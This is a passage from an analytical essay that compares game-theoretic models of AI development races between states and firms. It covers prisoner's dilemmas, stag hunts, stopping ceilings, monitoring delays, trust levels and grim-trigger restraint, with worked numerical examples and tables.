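Racing alone instead of holding back together raises a country's payoff by (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 0.25 × 8 = 2, but the danger from racing lowers it by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a stag hunt if *c* is 3. If the other country races, racing is better by 2 in both columns, and would be even if *c* were a thousand, because the country faces that danger either way.

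The result depends on the second racer adding nothing to the danger, which is one of the assumptions Abraham and colleagues would like to relax. If the second racer raised the expected loss to each country by more than 2, the country in the example would do better to hold back, even if it were certain that the other would race.

They also consider countries that earn something from AI each year until AGI arrives. If accelerating wastes money, a country earns more in the meantime by holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma in the left-hand column, suppose each country commits to one pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year. Joint restraint then becomes stable if holding back earns a country just over 0.11 more per year than racing alone would. This removes the temptation to race when the rival holds back, but doesn't by itself remove the reason to race when the rival races.

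### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar assumption. Two states can each deploy AGI at any time. Whichever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. The two positions are worth:

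- leading: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- following: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. Leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, where each state tries to deploy first although it expects a net loss.

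Suppose the follower gets nothing, AGI is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each state 200 and deployment costs 8. The suicide region covers AGI values from 10 to 60. If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects 40 − 40 − 8, or −8, and the follower expects −40. Doubling the cost of disaster to 400 raises the upper end of the region to 110 but leaves the lower end at 10. Tan infers that a worse disaster will not deter anyone, and that the value of waiting is "effectively zero".

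But if neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −8. The choice in the suicide region is therefore a stag hunt, and a state should go first only if it expects its rival to deploy. Above that region, deploying is the better choice even if the rival would have waited. A larger *D*, the loss from a disaster, widens the range in which two states could both hold back. If AGI were worth 80, each state would deploy whatever it expected of the other when *D* was 200, but when *D* was 400 it could reasonably wait if it expected the other to wait.

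Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. The model shows what a state will do if it expects defection, but provides no separate reason to expect defection.

The timing of the expected defection also matters. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises as research continues. If five more years cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 7%, with nothing else changing, leading would be worth 24.5 and following −14. A state that is certain its rival will deploy in five years therefore has no reason to deploy today, which is worth −8, and should instead deploy just before the rival does.

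The rival can make the same calculation. Each state then wants to deploy slightly before the other's planned date, so the planned dates move closer to the present, much as cooperation in a repeated game unravels when the players know which round is last. Tan doesn't spell out this argument, but it is a better defense of the suicide region than the claim that waiting is worthless. It requires each state to expect that deploying will eventually be worthwhile, and to be unable to respond in time if the other prepares to deploy early. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader wait while its rival was years from being able to deploy, but expects the same monitoring to set off a final sprint once the rival came close.

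Some developers also believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a state thinks its own AGI would be 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects going first to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, that reduction is worth 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 8, so the state would want to go first even if AGI had no value. Tan calls this the *saviour premium*. In this case a worse disaster does strengthen the motive to race, although two developers can't both be right that they are the safer one.

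Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45% would keep both states from rushing to deploy AGI until it was worth 110, the point at which deployment benefits the two states combined. Another is to make a leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be worth twice the loss from disaster to have the same effect, and Tan concedes that nobody could afford that.

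### When a careful leader should let a reckless rival race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a developer's own caution still makes a difference when its rival races. Two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every cognitive task, and each can race or "pause". The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

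They use a *contest function* to convert the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard into a chance of winning. If both race or both pause, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. With Δ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the probability is 88%. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 at the same σ.

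| | Front-runner wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 88% | 0% |
| Only the laggard races | 62% | 6% |
| Only the front-runner races | 97% | 15% |
| Both race | 88% | 15% |

Suppose the laggard is certain to race, and that the loser gets nothing from the winner's AI. If the front-runner races too, it wins safely 75% of the time (85% of 88%). If it pauses, it wins safely 62% of the time. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe victory by about 13 percentage points and the chance of disaster by about 9. It should pause if disaster is more than 1.35 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

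The laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If both developers pause, it wins 12% of the time. Racing while the front-runner pauses raises its chance of a safe victory to 32% but brings a 6% chance of disaster. It will join the pause only if disaster is more than 3.56 times as bad as victory is good. When that ratio is between 1.35 and 3.56, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. If the loser could keep half the value of a safe victory, the laggard's threshold would fall to 1.28.

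A state without a lead should hold back only if disaster would be much worse relative to victory than it would need to be for a state with one. Two evenly matched states will both race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Only above 8.9 should either hold back against a rival that is certain to race. Expecting a rival to race can therefore justify racing if the two states are level, and holding back if one is well ahead of the other.

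A state that "pauses" in this model in effect continues to develop superintelligence with full precautions, and a front-runner that pauses still wins 62% of the time against a racing laggard. If the front-runner really stopped, the laggard would win and the chance of disaster would be 15%, the same as if both raced. The front-runner would then do better to race, however bad the disaster. When the rival is certain to race, the result therefore supports more careful development by the leader, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a case for a moratorium.

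They also suggest that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control as large, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterward. These steps show growing concern, but it is hard to tell from them whether any government puts the ratio above 3.56.

### How bad it would be to lose

Those who favor racing usually begin with how much the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A state whose nuclear deterrent is about to become worthless has a reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project is finished. Such a large advantage would also probably require AI to improve extremely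 fast, and that is when developers would find the AI hardest to control. And the few people in charge of the superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as others, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

The danger of war also limits how useful a lead can be. A leader whose models can be stolen won't stay ahead for long, and rivals who can't steal them may attack instead. Katzke and Futerman think a rival would hold off attacking if it believed it could win the race itself, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

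In one illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. This threshold is high because holding back together is worth five times as much as racing alone. But a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0.

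They also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, but it would hold back if doing so could lower the chance of China building to below 10%.

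The best-known reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes his 2024 essay at length. He argues that governments worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also understand that a lag of months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. This is a serious objection to the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state expects to control what it builds and to keep a secret project safe from attack, racing alone might be worth more to it than joint restraint.

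The forum post includes a calculation of how likely disaster must be before a state is better off not building when its rival doesn't build. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and that both sides get 0 if nobody builds. A state that builds alone at a 10% risk of disaster expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, or 0. Above 10%, it prefers not to build if its rival won't. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster, so it rises to 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good.

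The post was partly a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. He reasoned that a country attacked with nuclear weapons can strike back, but a country that has given up AI would have no response if a rival secretly built a safe superintelligence. According to the post, the fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a state that builds alone can't lose the race. Ash's point about secrecy still stands, though, because it concerns the chance that the rival is building, and in the post's model a state does better to build if its rival is building.

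That recommendation relies on the main model's assumption that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one, so that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A commenter on the post questioned this assumption. Suppose instead that the loser also finishes its AI, and that each AI has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both states build, the chance of disaster is 36%, which gives each an expected loss of 0.36 × 9, or 3.24. A state that holds back faces a 20% chance of disaster and an 80% chance that its rival wins without one. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.6, so it should hold back even if its rival is certain to build.

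With these payoffs, holding back is the better reply whenever each AI's chance of causing a disaster is above 11%. If the loser finishes its AI only half the time, the threshold rises to 22%. So someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner about how bad losing would be might still oppose joining a race if they expect the second-best AI to be dangerous too.

### Whether racing makes the rival race

So far the rival's choice has been fixed, but a developer may be able to influence it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing. In it, a developer gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that getting AGI first would bring lasting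 dominance. Each new generation of AI may be only a little better than the last, and a rival slightly behind could steal a model to catch up or sabotage the leader's data centers.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their revised payoffs it is still never worse than restraint. Both choices earn 3 if the rival holds back, while racing earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favor racing. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but this result depends only on how the payoffs are ranked. Their case therefore depends on their other claim, that a developer's restraint makes its rival substantially less likely to race.

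Under the revised payoffs, holding back is better than racing only if it lowers the probability that the rival races by more than a third. A developer that races expects 3 minus twice that probability, while one that holds back expects 3 minus three times it. If the rival is 60% likely to race against a developer that races, racing is worth 1.8. Holding back is worth 2.1 if it lowers the probability to 30%, but only 1.5 if it lowers it to 50%.

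Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some reasons to expect racing to make a rival more likely to race. It may convince the rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination, or that joint restraint was never possible. In July 2025 they thought that a race to AGI had not yet begun, because governments had invested fairly little in the most advanced models and talent still moved between countries. Neither observation measures how strongly one side responds to the other. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. In a footnote they allow that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

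Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the case for racing. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. Safety researchers may also need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so a slower pace could slow safety work too. They answer that very fast progress would also make it harder for the leader to stay in control. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. That is a good argument against both sides racing, but a weaker reason for one side to hold back if its rival would set the same pace alone.

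The table below compares these works' assumptions. The last column gives the choice that follows from each work's assumptions when the rival is certain to race.

| Work | Winner's prize | Whether disaster is shared | Whether racing makes the rival race | Against a certain racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Depends on enmity | Yes; the risk depends on the winner's safety | Not modeled; teams choose at once | Cut safety if enmity is high |
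| Abraham and colleagues | Any size | Yes; a second racer adds no risk | Not in the one-round game | Race |
| Tan | Nearly everything | Yes; the risk is the same for leader and follower | Assumes the rival is already racing | Deploy first |
| Roussel and colleagues | Adjustable, up to everything | Yes; the risk depends on the winner's safety | Not modeled; states choose at once | Hold back if far enough ahead and disaster is bad enough |
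| Katzke and Futerman | Decisive military advantage | Yes, including war | Yes; it may also provoke an attack | Race |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | As good as losing is bad | Yes; only the winner's AI is dangerous | Not modeled; states choose at once | Race, unless the loser's AI is dangerous too |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Smaller than supporters of racing think | Yes | Yes, substantially | No position |

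## A model in which each developer would stop if the other stopped

Most of the models above have each side choose its pace once, without seeing what the other does. Real developers watch each other and can change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other over time. Either firm can stop developing at any moment, but it can't start again. If both firms are rational, know this about each other and see at once when the other stops, then the fear that a rival will never stop can't keep them racing past a certain point. That fear can keep them racing past it if a stop takes too long to notice, or if the firms doubt each other too much.

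### When to stop if the rival has stopped

Each firm's technology starts at level 0 and improves at the same constant speed, say one level per year, until that firm stops. A firm that stops after three years stays at level 3 permanently. It keeps earning profits, which are higher the better its own technology is and lower the better its rival's is. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still developing, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster may strike at a given moment, depends only on how advanced the leader is, so a second racer adds no danger, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

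Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another month. If the month would raise all its future profits by 2% and carry a 1% chance of losing them, it should continue, but if the chance of loss is 3%, it should stop. The firm should continue as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of losing them. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

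Fudenberg and Koh assume that the further the firm pulls ahead, the less this comparison favors continuing, so the firm has a single best stopping point. They also assume that progress raises a firm's profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is close behind as when its rival is far behind.

### The ceiling and the floor

If two firms are level and one of them keeps wrongly expecting the other to stop where it is, that firm continues as long as its profit growth exceeds the hazard. It eventually stops when the hazard catches up with the profit growth of a firm whose rival is level with it. That point is the *ceiling*. In every equilibrium of the version with perfect observation, the frontier (the level of the more advanced firm) stays at or below the ceiling.

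The proof works backward from the last firm to stop. Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and firm A stops there. Firm B is then level with a rival that has stopped advancing, and the hazard now matches what B could gain by continuing, so B stops immediately. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger at once and let it keep its profits.

If A continues past the ceiling, its best outcome is that B stays where it is while A pulls ahead. Even then, the hazard would outweigh the growth in A's profits, and A would do worse still if B also advanced. A therefore stops at the ceiling whatever it expects B to do next, and the same reasoning applies to B. Backward induction leads to restraint here because the last firm still developing would rather stop, whereas it rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

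The *floor* is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. The frontier always reaches at least the floor. The last firm to stop has a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, so it has at least as much reason to continue. The two firms also won't stop together before the floor, because each would gain by continuing once the other had stopped.

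Between these limits, both firms may stop at the ceiling, or one may stop early and the other may go somewhat further without reaching the ceiling. A firm may accept the weaker position because stopping early also makes its rival stop sooner.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm at level *x* earns its market share times a prize that grows as e^(β*x*). If its rival is at level *y*, its share is e^(γ*x*) / (e^(γ*x*) + e^(γ*y*)). The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows as e^(κ*t*). Let β be 0.3, γ be 1, κ be 0.4 and λ₀ be 0.2 a year.

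When the firms are level, each has half the market. A firm's progress then raises its profits at a total rate of 0.8, made up of β from the growing prize and γ/2 from customers it wins from its rival. The hazard reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4*t*) equals 4, so the ceiling is 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5 years.

A monopolist has less and less to gain from market share, because it soon has nearly all of it. Its profits grow at a rate of 0.3 + 1/(e^*t* + 1), which also starts at 0.8 but falls to about 0.43 after 1.9 years. The hazard has risen to 0.43 by then, so the floor is about 1.9 years.

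The chance of disaster is 44% before the frontier reaches the floor and 78% before it reaches the ceiling. If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, neither would expect to win customers from the other, so the growth of the prize would be their only reason to continue. They would then stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about one year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then.

Without a binding agreement, the firms would not both stop this early. If one stopped after a year, the other could still raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 while facing a hazard of 0.3, so it would continue. A developer's claim that it would stop if its rival did is therefore false at that stage and becomes true only at the ceiling. Even two rational firms with perfect information go well past the point where both would have liked to stop.

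The following table changes one parameter at a time. Its last column gives the chance of disaster if the frontier reaches the ceiling.

| Change | Floor (years) | Ceiling (years) | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Prize grows faster (β from 0.3 to 0.5) | 2.6 | 4.0 | 86% |
| No contest for market share (γ from 1 to 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Fiercer contest (γ from 1 to 2) | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |
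| Higher starting hazard (λ₀ from 0.2 to 0.4) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Faster-growing hazard (κ from 0.4 to 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 53% |

Rivalry causes most of the harm. Without a contest for market share, the ceiling drops to the point the firms would have chosen together. A fiercer contest always raises the ceiling, but it first raises the floor and then lowers it. The floor rises at first because a monopolist has more reason to advance. It falls when the contest is so fierce that a small lead wins almost the whole market, which leaves little to gain from advancing further.

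A higher starting hazard lowers the chance of disaster at the ceiling, because the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.8 in either case and take longer to get there if it starts lower. A technology that looks safe at first can therefore be more likely to end in disaster.

These results depend on how technology affects profits. In another of the paper's examples, firms choose how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. With one set of numbers, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59, so competition takes the frontier hardly any further than a monopolist would. A larger market lowers both limits because firms in it already earn high margins, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage. By contrast, in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race when the market is above a critical size,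 even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

### When a stop takes time to notice

The proof of the ceiling requires firm B to see immediately that firm A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and until then it can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

A simpler case isolates the effect of the delay by holding the hazard constant and starting both firms at the ceiling. In the numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing. Because the hazard exceeds the 50% rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, either firm would stop as soon as it saw that the other had.

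The table gives the value of each outcome to one firm, in years of current profit, for two average delays.

| Outcome | Average delay of 2 years | Average delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| *J*: both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| *S*: rival has stopped; the firm stops on noticing | 5.45 | 8.08 |
| *F*: the firm stops first; rival stops on noticing | 3.24 | 6.27 |
| *R*: both race until disaster | 1.18 | 1.18 |
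| *A*: the firm stops alone; rival never stops | 0.74 | 0.74 |

If both stop now, each has a safe stream of profits worth 1/0.1, or 10 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow at 25% a year, but discounting and the hazard together reduce their value at 110% a year, so racing is worth 1/(1.10 − 0.25), or about 1.18 years of current profit.

Until its rival notices, a firm that stops first loses profits as the rival pulls ahead, and it still faces the danger from the rival's continued development. If the rival takes two years on average to notice, there is a two-in-three chance that disaster strikes first. As the average delay grows, the value of stopping first falls toward 0.74, the value of stopping when the rival never stops. At an average delay of 15 years, it equals 1.18, the value of racing.

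If the delay is longer than that, endless racing is an equilibrium. Each firm expects the other to race until it sees its rival stop, and would lose too much by stopping first. This holds even though both firms are rational, know that they both are, and would stop immediately if they saw the other stop. But there is also an equilibrium in which they stop together without waiting for news, because each expects the other to stop on an agreed date.

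If the average delay is shorter than 15 years, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first. But each would rather stop second. With a two-year delay, for example, the second firm to stop gets 5.45 and the first gets 3.24. Each firm may therefore hold out in the hope that the other stops first, which game theorists call a *war of attrition*.

The war of attrition is short when news travels with little delay. If the delay averages a month, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.5 years of profit, while each month in which both firms race costs each of them about 0.6 years of profit. Holding out for several months would therefore cost a firm more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling is of the same order as the average delay. Better monitoring, for example by outside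 evaluators who work inside each company, could therefore bring the frontier close to the ceiling.

The 15-year threshold suggests that slow news alone is a weak explanation for endless racing, at least between patient firms. The example assumes a very high hazard, but the threshold would still be 15 years if the hazard and both profit rates were divided by ten. Impatience matters more, since the threshold would drop to a year and a half if the firms discounted the future at 100% a year. A developer that has to satisfy investors within a year or two might refuse to stop first even though its rival would eventually follow.

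### When the rival might never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm be one of two types. A rational firm has the payoffs above, while a "crazy" firm never stops. Each firm knows its own type and thinks its rival is rational with probability *p*, which measures its *trust*. A crazy firm needn't be irrational in the ordinary sense, since a developer convinced that its technology was harmless would also never stop. The possibility that a firm is crazy can affect the race even when both firms are rational.

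If its rival never stops, a firm can't end the danger by stopping, and it does better to race (*R* = 1.18) than to stop alone (*A* = 0.74). A firm that stops therefore risks losing *R* − *A*, or 0.44. Two rational firms can avoid endless racing in one of two ways.

The developers can stop together on a date that both expect. Each is then tempted to race a little longer and stop only after seeing that the rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, a developer that waits to check loses *J* − *S*, or 4.55 with a two-year delay, because the hazard continues in the meantime. If the rival never stops, the developer gains 0.44 by checking. Stopping together is an equilibrium only if the expected loss from checking is at least as large as the expected gain. With these numbers, and with *p* as the probability that the rival is rational, *p* × 4.55 must be at least (1 − *p*) × 0.44, so *p* must be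 at least 8.7%.

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Compared with racing forever, the firm that stops first gains *F* − *R*, or 2.07, if its rival is rational and loses 0.44 if it is not. Stopping first has the higher expected payoff if *p* is above 17.4%.

The two conditions divide the possible levels of trust into three zones. The figures in the second column are for the two-year delay.

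| Zone | Trust (*p*) | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8.7% | *p*(*J* − *S*) < (1 − *p*)(*R* − *A*) | No firm ever stops, in any equilibrium |
| Intermediate | 8.7% to 17.4% | *p*(*J* − *S*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*R* − *A*), but *p*(*F* − *R*) ≤ (1 − *p*)(*R* − *A*) | Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever; both are equilibria |
| High | Above 17.4% | *p*(*F* − *R*) > (1 − *p*)(*R* − *A*) | Stopping together is an equilibrium; two rational firms can't be certain to race forever |

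In the low zone, disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational and each would stop if the other did. Neither firm will stop first or trust the other to stop on an agreed date. This is the clearest case of a race driven by expected defection rather than actual defection. The same two firms could have stopped if they had trusted each other more, with nothing else changed.

In the intermediate zone, each firm must trust that the rival is the type that would stop if the other did, and must also expect the rival to stop on the same date. Two firms with identical payoffs and trust may therefore either stop immediately or race to disaster, as in a stag hunt. An agreement on a fixed date could lead them to stop even if nobody enforced it.

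Being in the high zone doesn't guarantee that two rational firms will stop. The paper's upper limit on the probability that both race forever is the odds of a rational rival at the zone's lower edge, divided by the actual odds, then squared. With a two-year delay, the odds at the edge are 0.21. If trust is 50%, the actual odds are 1 and the limit is about 4%. If trust is 20%, just inside the zone, the actual odds are 0.25 and the limit is 71%. These are worst cases, and the two firms may still stop at once.

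These percentages depend on how desperate the situation is. In the example, a firm should consider stopping even with a rival it trusts only 10%, because racing is nearly worthless and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, with the same two-year delay, the low zone would extend up to 38%. If the firms also discounted the future at 30% a year, it would extend to 64%. Amodei doubts that authoritarian countries would ever stop, which implies very little trust in their developers and would probably put an American company in the low zone under any of these assumptions. A company that gave its rival even odds of stopping would be in the high zone in the original example but in the low zone in the last one.

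In this model, firms that were sure of each other could stop, but doubt about a rival's character can keep them from doing so. Doubt had the opposite effect in the model by Kreps and colleagues, where it sustained restraint between players who would have raced if they had been sure of each other.

### Why more transparency can first hurt and then help

Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines a plan to stop together, because each firm can more easily check on the other before committing itself. If checking is easy enough, both firms check and neither stops.

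Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If a stop takes more than about two and a half years to notice on average, the firms are in the intermediate zone and can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about six months and two and a half years, they are in the low zone. Each firm would learn of a rival's stop soon enough to prefer waiting for proof of it, but too late for either to risk stopping first, so every equilibrium is an endless race. If the average delay is about six months or less, stopping first is worthwhile and the firms are in the high zone.

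In that last case, the plan to stop together on an agreed date still fails, and one firm has to stop first. When news travels this fast, the minimum trust needed for stopping together to work has risen above the level at which a firm gains by stopping first. The intermediate zone then disappears, and the low zone ends at the level of trust where a firm begins to gain by stopping first.

For the example, the effect of faster news depends on the level of trust as follows:

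| Trust | Effect of shortening the delay |
|---|---|
| Below 4.7% | None; the firms race forever even if news is instant |
| 4.7% to 6.9% | The firms race forever until news is fast enough for one to stop first |
| 6.9% to 11.7% | The firms lose the chance to stop together before either is willing to stop first |
| Above 11.7% | One firm becomes willing to stop first before they lose the chance to stop together |

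The harmful range is fairly narrow and would shift with different payoffs, but the result suggests that better monitoring doesn't always make a pause easier. If two developers barely trust each other, a system that reveals a violation after one year could do more harm than one that reveals it after three. The danger is greatest when an agreement requires both sides to stop on the same day. If one side stops first, every improvement in monitoring helps.

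Monitoring can't replace trust entirely, because a developer that stops first has to decide before monitoring can show whether its rival will follow. Even if each developer sees the other's stop instantly, it won't stop first if it thinks the rival is less than 4.7% likely to follow.

### Two equal firms, a permanent stop and a known hazard

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* start from the same position, move at the same speed and earn profits in the same way. Real developers differ in all three respects. A firm that is behind may need to catch up before it is willing to stop, and a leader may be willing to stop only while it stays ahead. An appendix to the paper proves that the argument for the ceiling extends to any number of identical firms, even when each additional firm adds to the danger. But the results about delay and trust cover only two firms. More rivals would probably make trust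 harder to establish, since a single firm that never stops is enough to keep everyone in danger.

If additional racers do add to the danger, the ceiling may be higher, because it depends on the lower hazard that a single firm would create alone. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that when one firm stops, this could then encourage its rivals to continue, because continuing becomes safer for them.

Another assumption of the model is that danger ends when development does, but AI systems already in use might remain dangerous. If the risk stays forever at the highest level it reached before both firms stopped, stopping only keeps it from rising further. A firm facing a high but steady risk then has little reason to stop, and a higher risk can even prolong the race because the firm has less of a future to protect. In the market-share example, permanent risk would remove the ceiling. When the firms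 are level, their profits grow at a rate of 0.8, while the loss from letting the permanent risk rise never exceeds 0.4 on the same scale, so neither firm would ever stop merely because the other had just stopped.

A permanent stop is also a strong assumption, because a laboratory can usually restart a training run it has paused. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume, and also consider capabilities that firms keep hidden until release. Once a firm can resume, its threat to do so may deter its rival from racing, but the ceiling no longer holds.

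Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose instead that, in the market-share example, one developer thinks the starting hazard is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The first would put the ceiling at 5.2 years and the second at 3.5. Between 3.5 and 5.2 years, the more worried developer would stop if its rival did, but the rival would continue even if the other stopped. The worried developer might mistake its rival for a firm that would never stop, when the two only disagree about the danger.

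The firms in the model also cannot learn about the hazard by watching each other. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay deploying its AI to benefit from its rivals' experiments. A developer unsure how dangerous the next step is might therefore want its rival to take that step first, and so would have a reason to hold back even if it expected the rival to race.

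## How the threat of a later race can hold developers back

The threat of a later race can lead a developer to hold back now if it believes it can still prevent that race. For example, it may expect its rival to race next year only if the developer races first.

### Restraint until the first defection

Suppose two developers choose each year between restraint and racing, with no known final year. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they chose only once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, a developer shows restraint until either of them races, and then races in every later year.

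A developer that races against a rival following a grim trigger gains 2 this year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the later years have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, so the total loss equals the gain. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium if the next year counts at least half as much as this one.

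That weight is the developer's patience multiplied by the chance that the contest will still be going on. A developer that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and sees a 60% chance that nobody will have won by then, gives next year a weight of 54% and holds back. If it sees only a 50% chance, the weight falls to 45% and it races. A developer that thinks a decisive lead is close is therefore hard to deter.

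The economist James Friedman analyzed this kind of threat in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). As Fudenberg and Maskin describe the result, players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a single-round equilibrium, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good. The players have to be patient enough, as in the example.

Racing every year is also an equilibrium, so a developer still has to judge which kind of rival it faces. The table shows one developer's total payoff when each side either follows a grim trigger or always races, assuming next year counts 90% as much as this one.

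| | Rival follows a grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer follows a grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Developer always races | 14 | 10 |

These totals form a stag hunt. If the rival always races, the developer loses only 1 by trying restraint, because it switches to racing after one bad year. If the rival follows a grim trigger, the developer gains 16. It should try restraint if it thinks the rival is at least 6% likely to follow a grim trigger. If next year counts only 60% as much as this one, the required probability rises to 50%.

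### A safety threshold and speeds that can change

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning to AI firms. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Unlike in their earlier model, a firm that pauses can start again.

A *safety threshold* is the highest level of AI capability that safety research and the institutions meant to manage AI can keep up with. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the frontier is above the threshold. It could then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms *pace* when they advance together with the threshold.

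A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is ½. Time is measured in arbitrary units, called periods here.

Suppose both firms start on the threshold and the hazard is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above it. If both pace, each firm's profits grow at 2 × ½ − 1 × ½, or 0.5. With discounting, that is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4 periods of current profit. If both race, profits grow at 1 but the hazard threatens them, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. The same method gives the payoffs when each firm picks one speed and keeps it forever:

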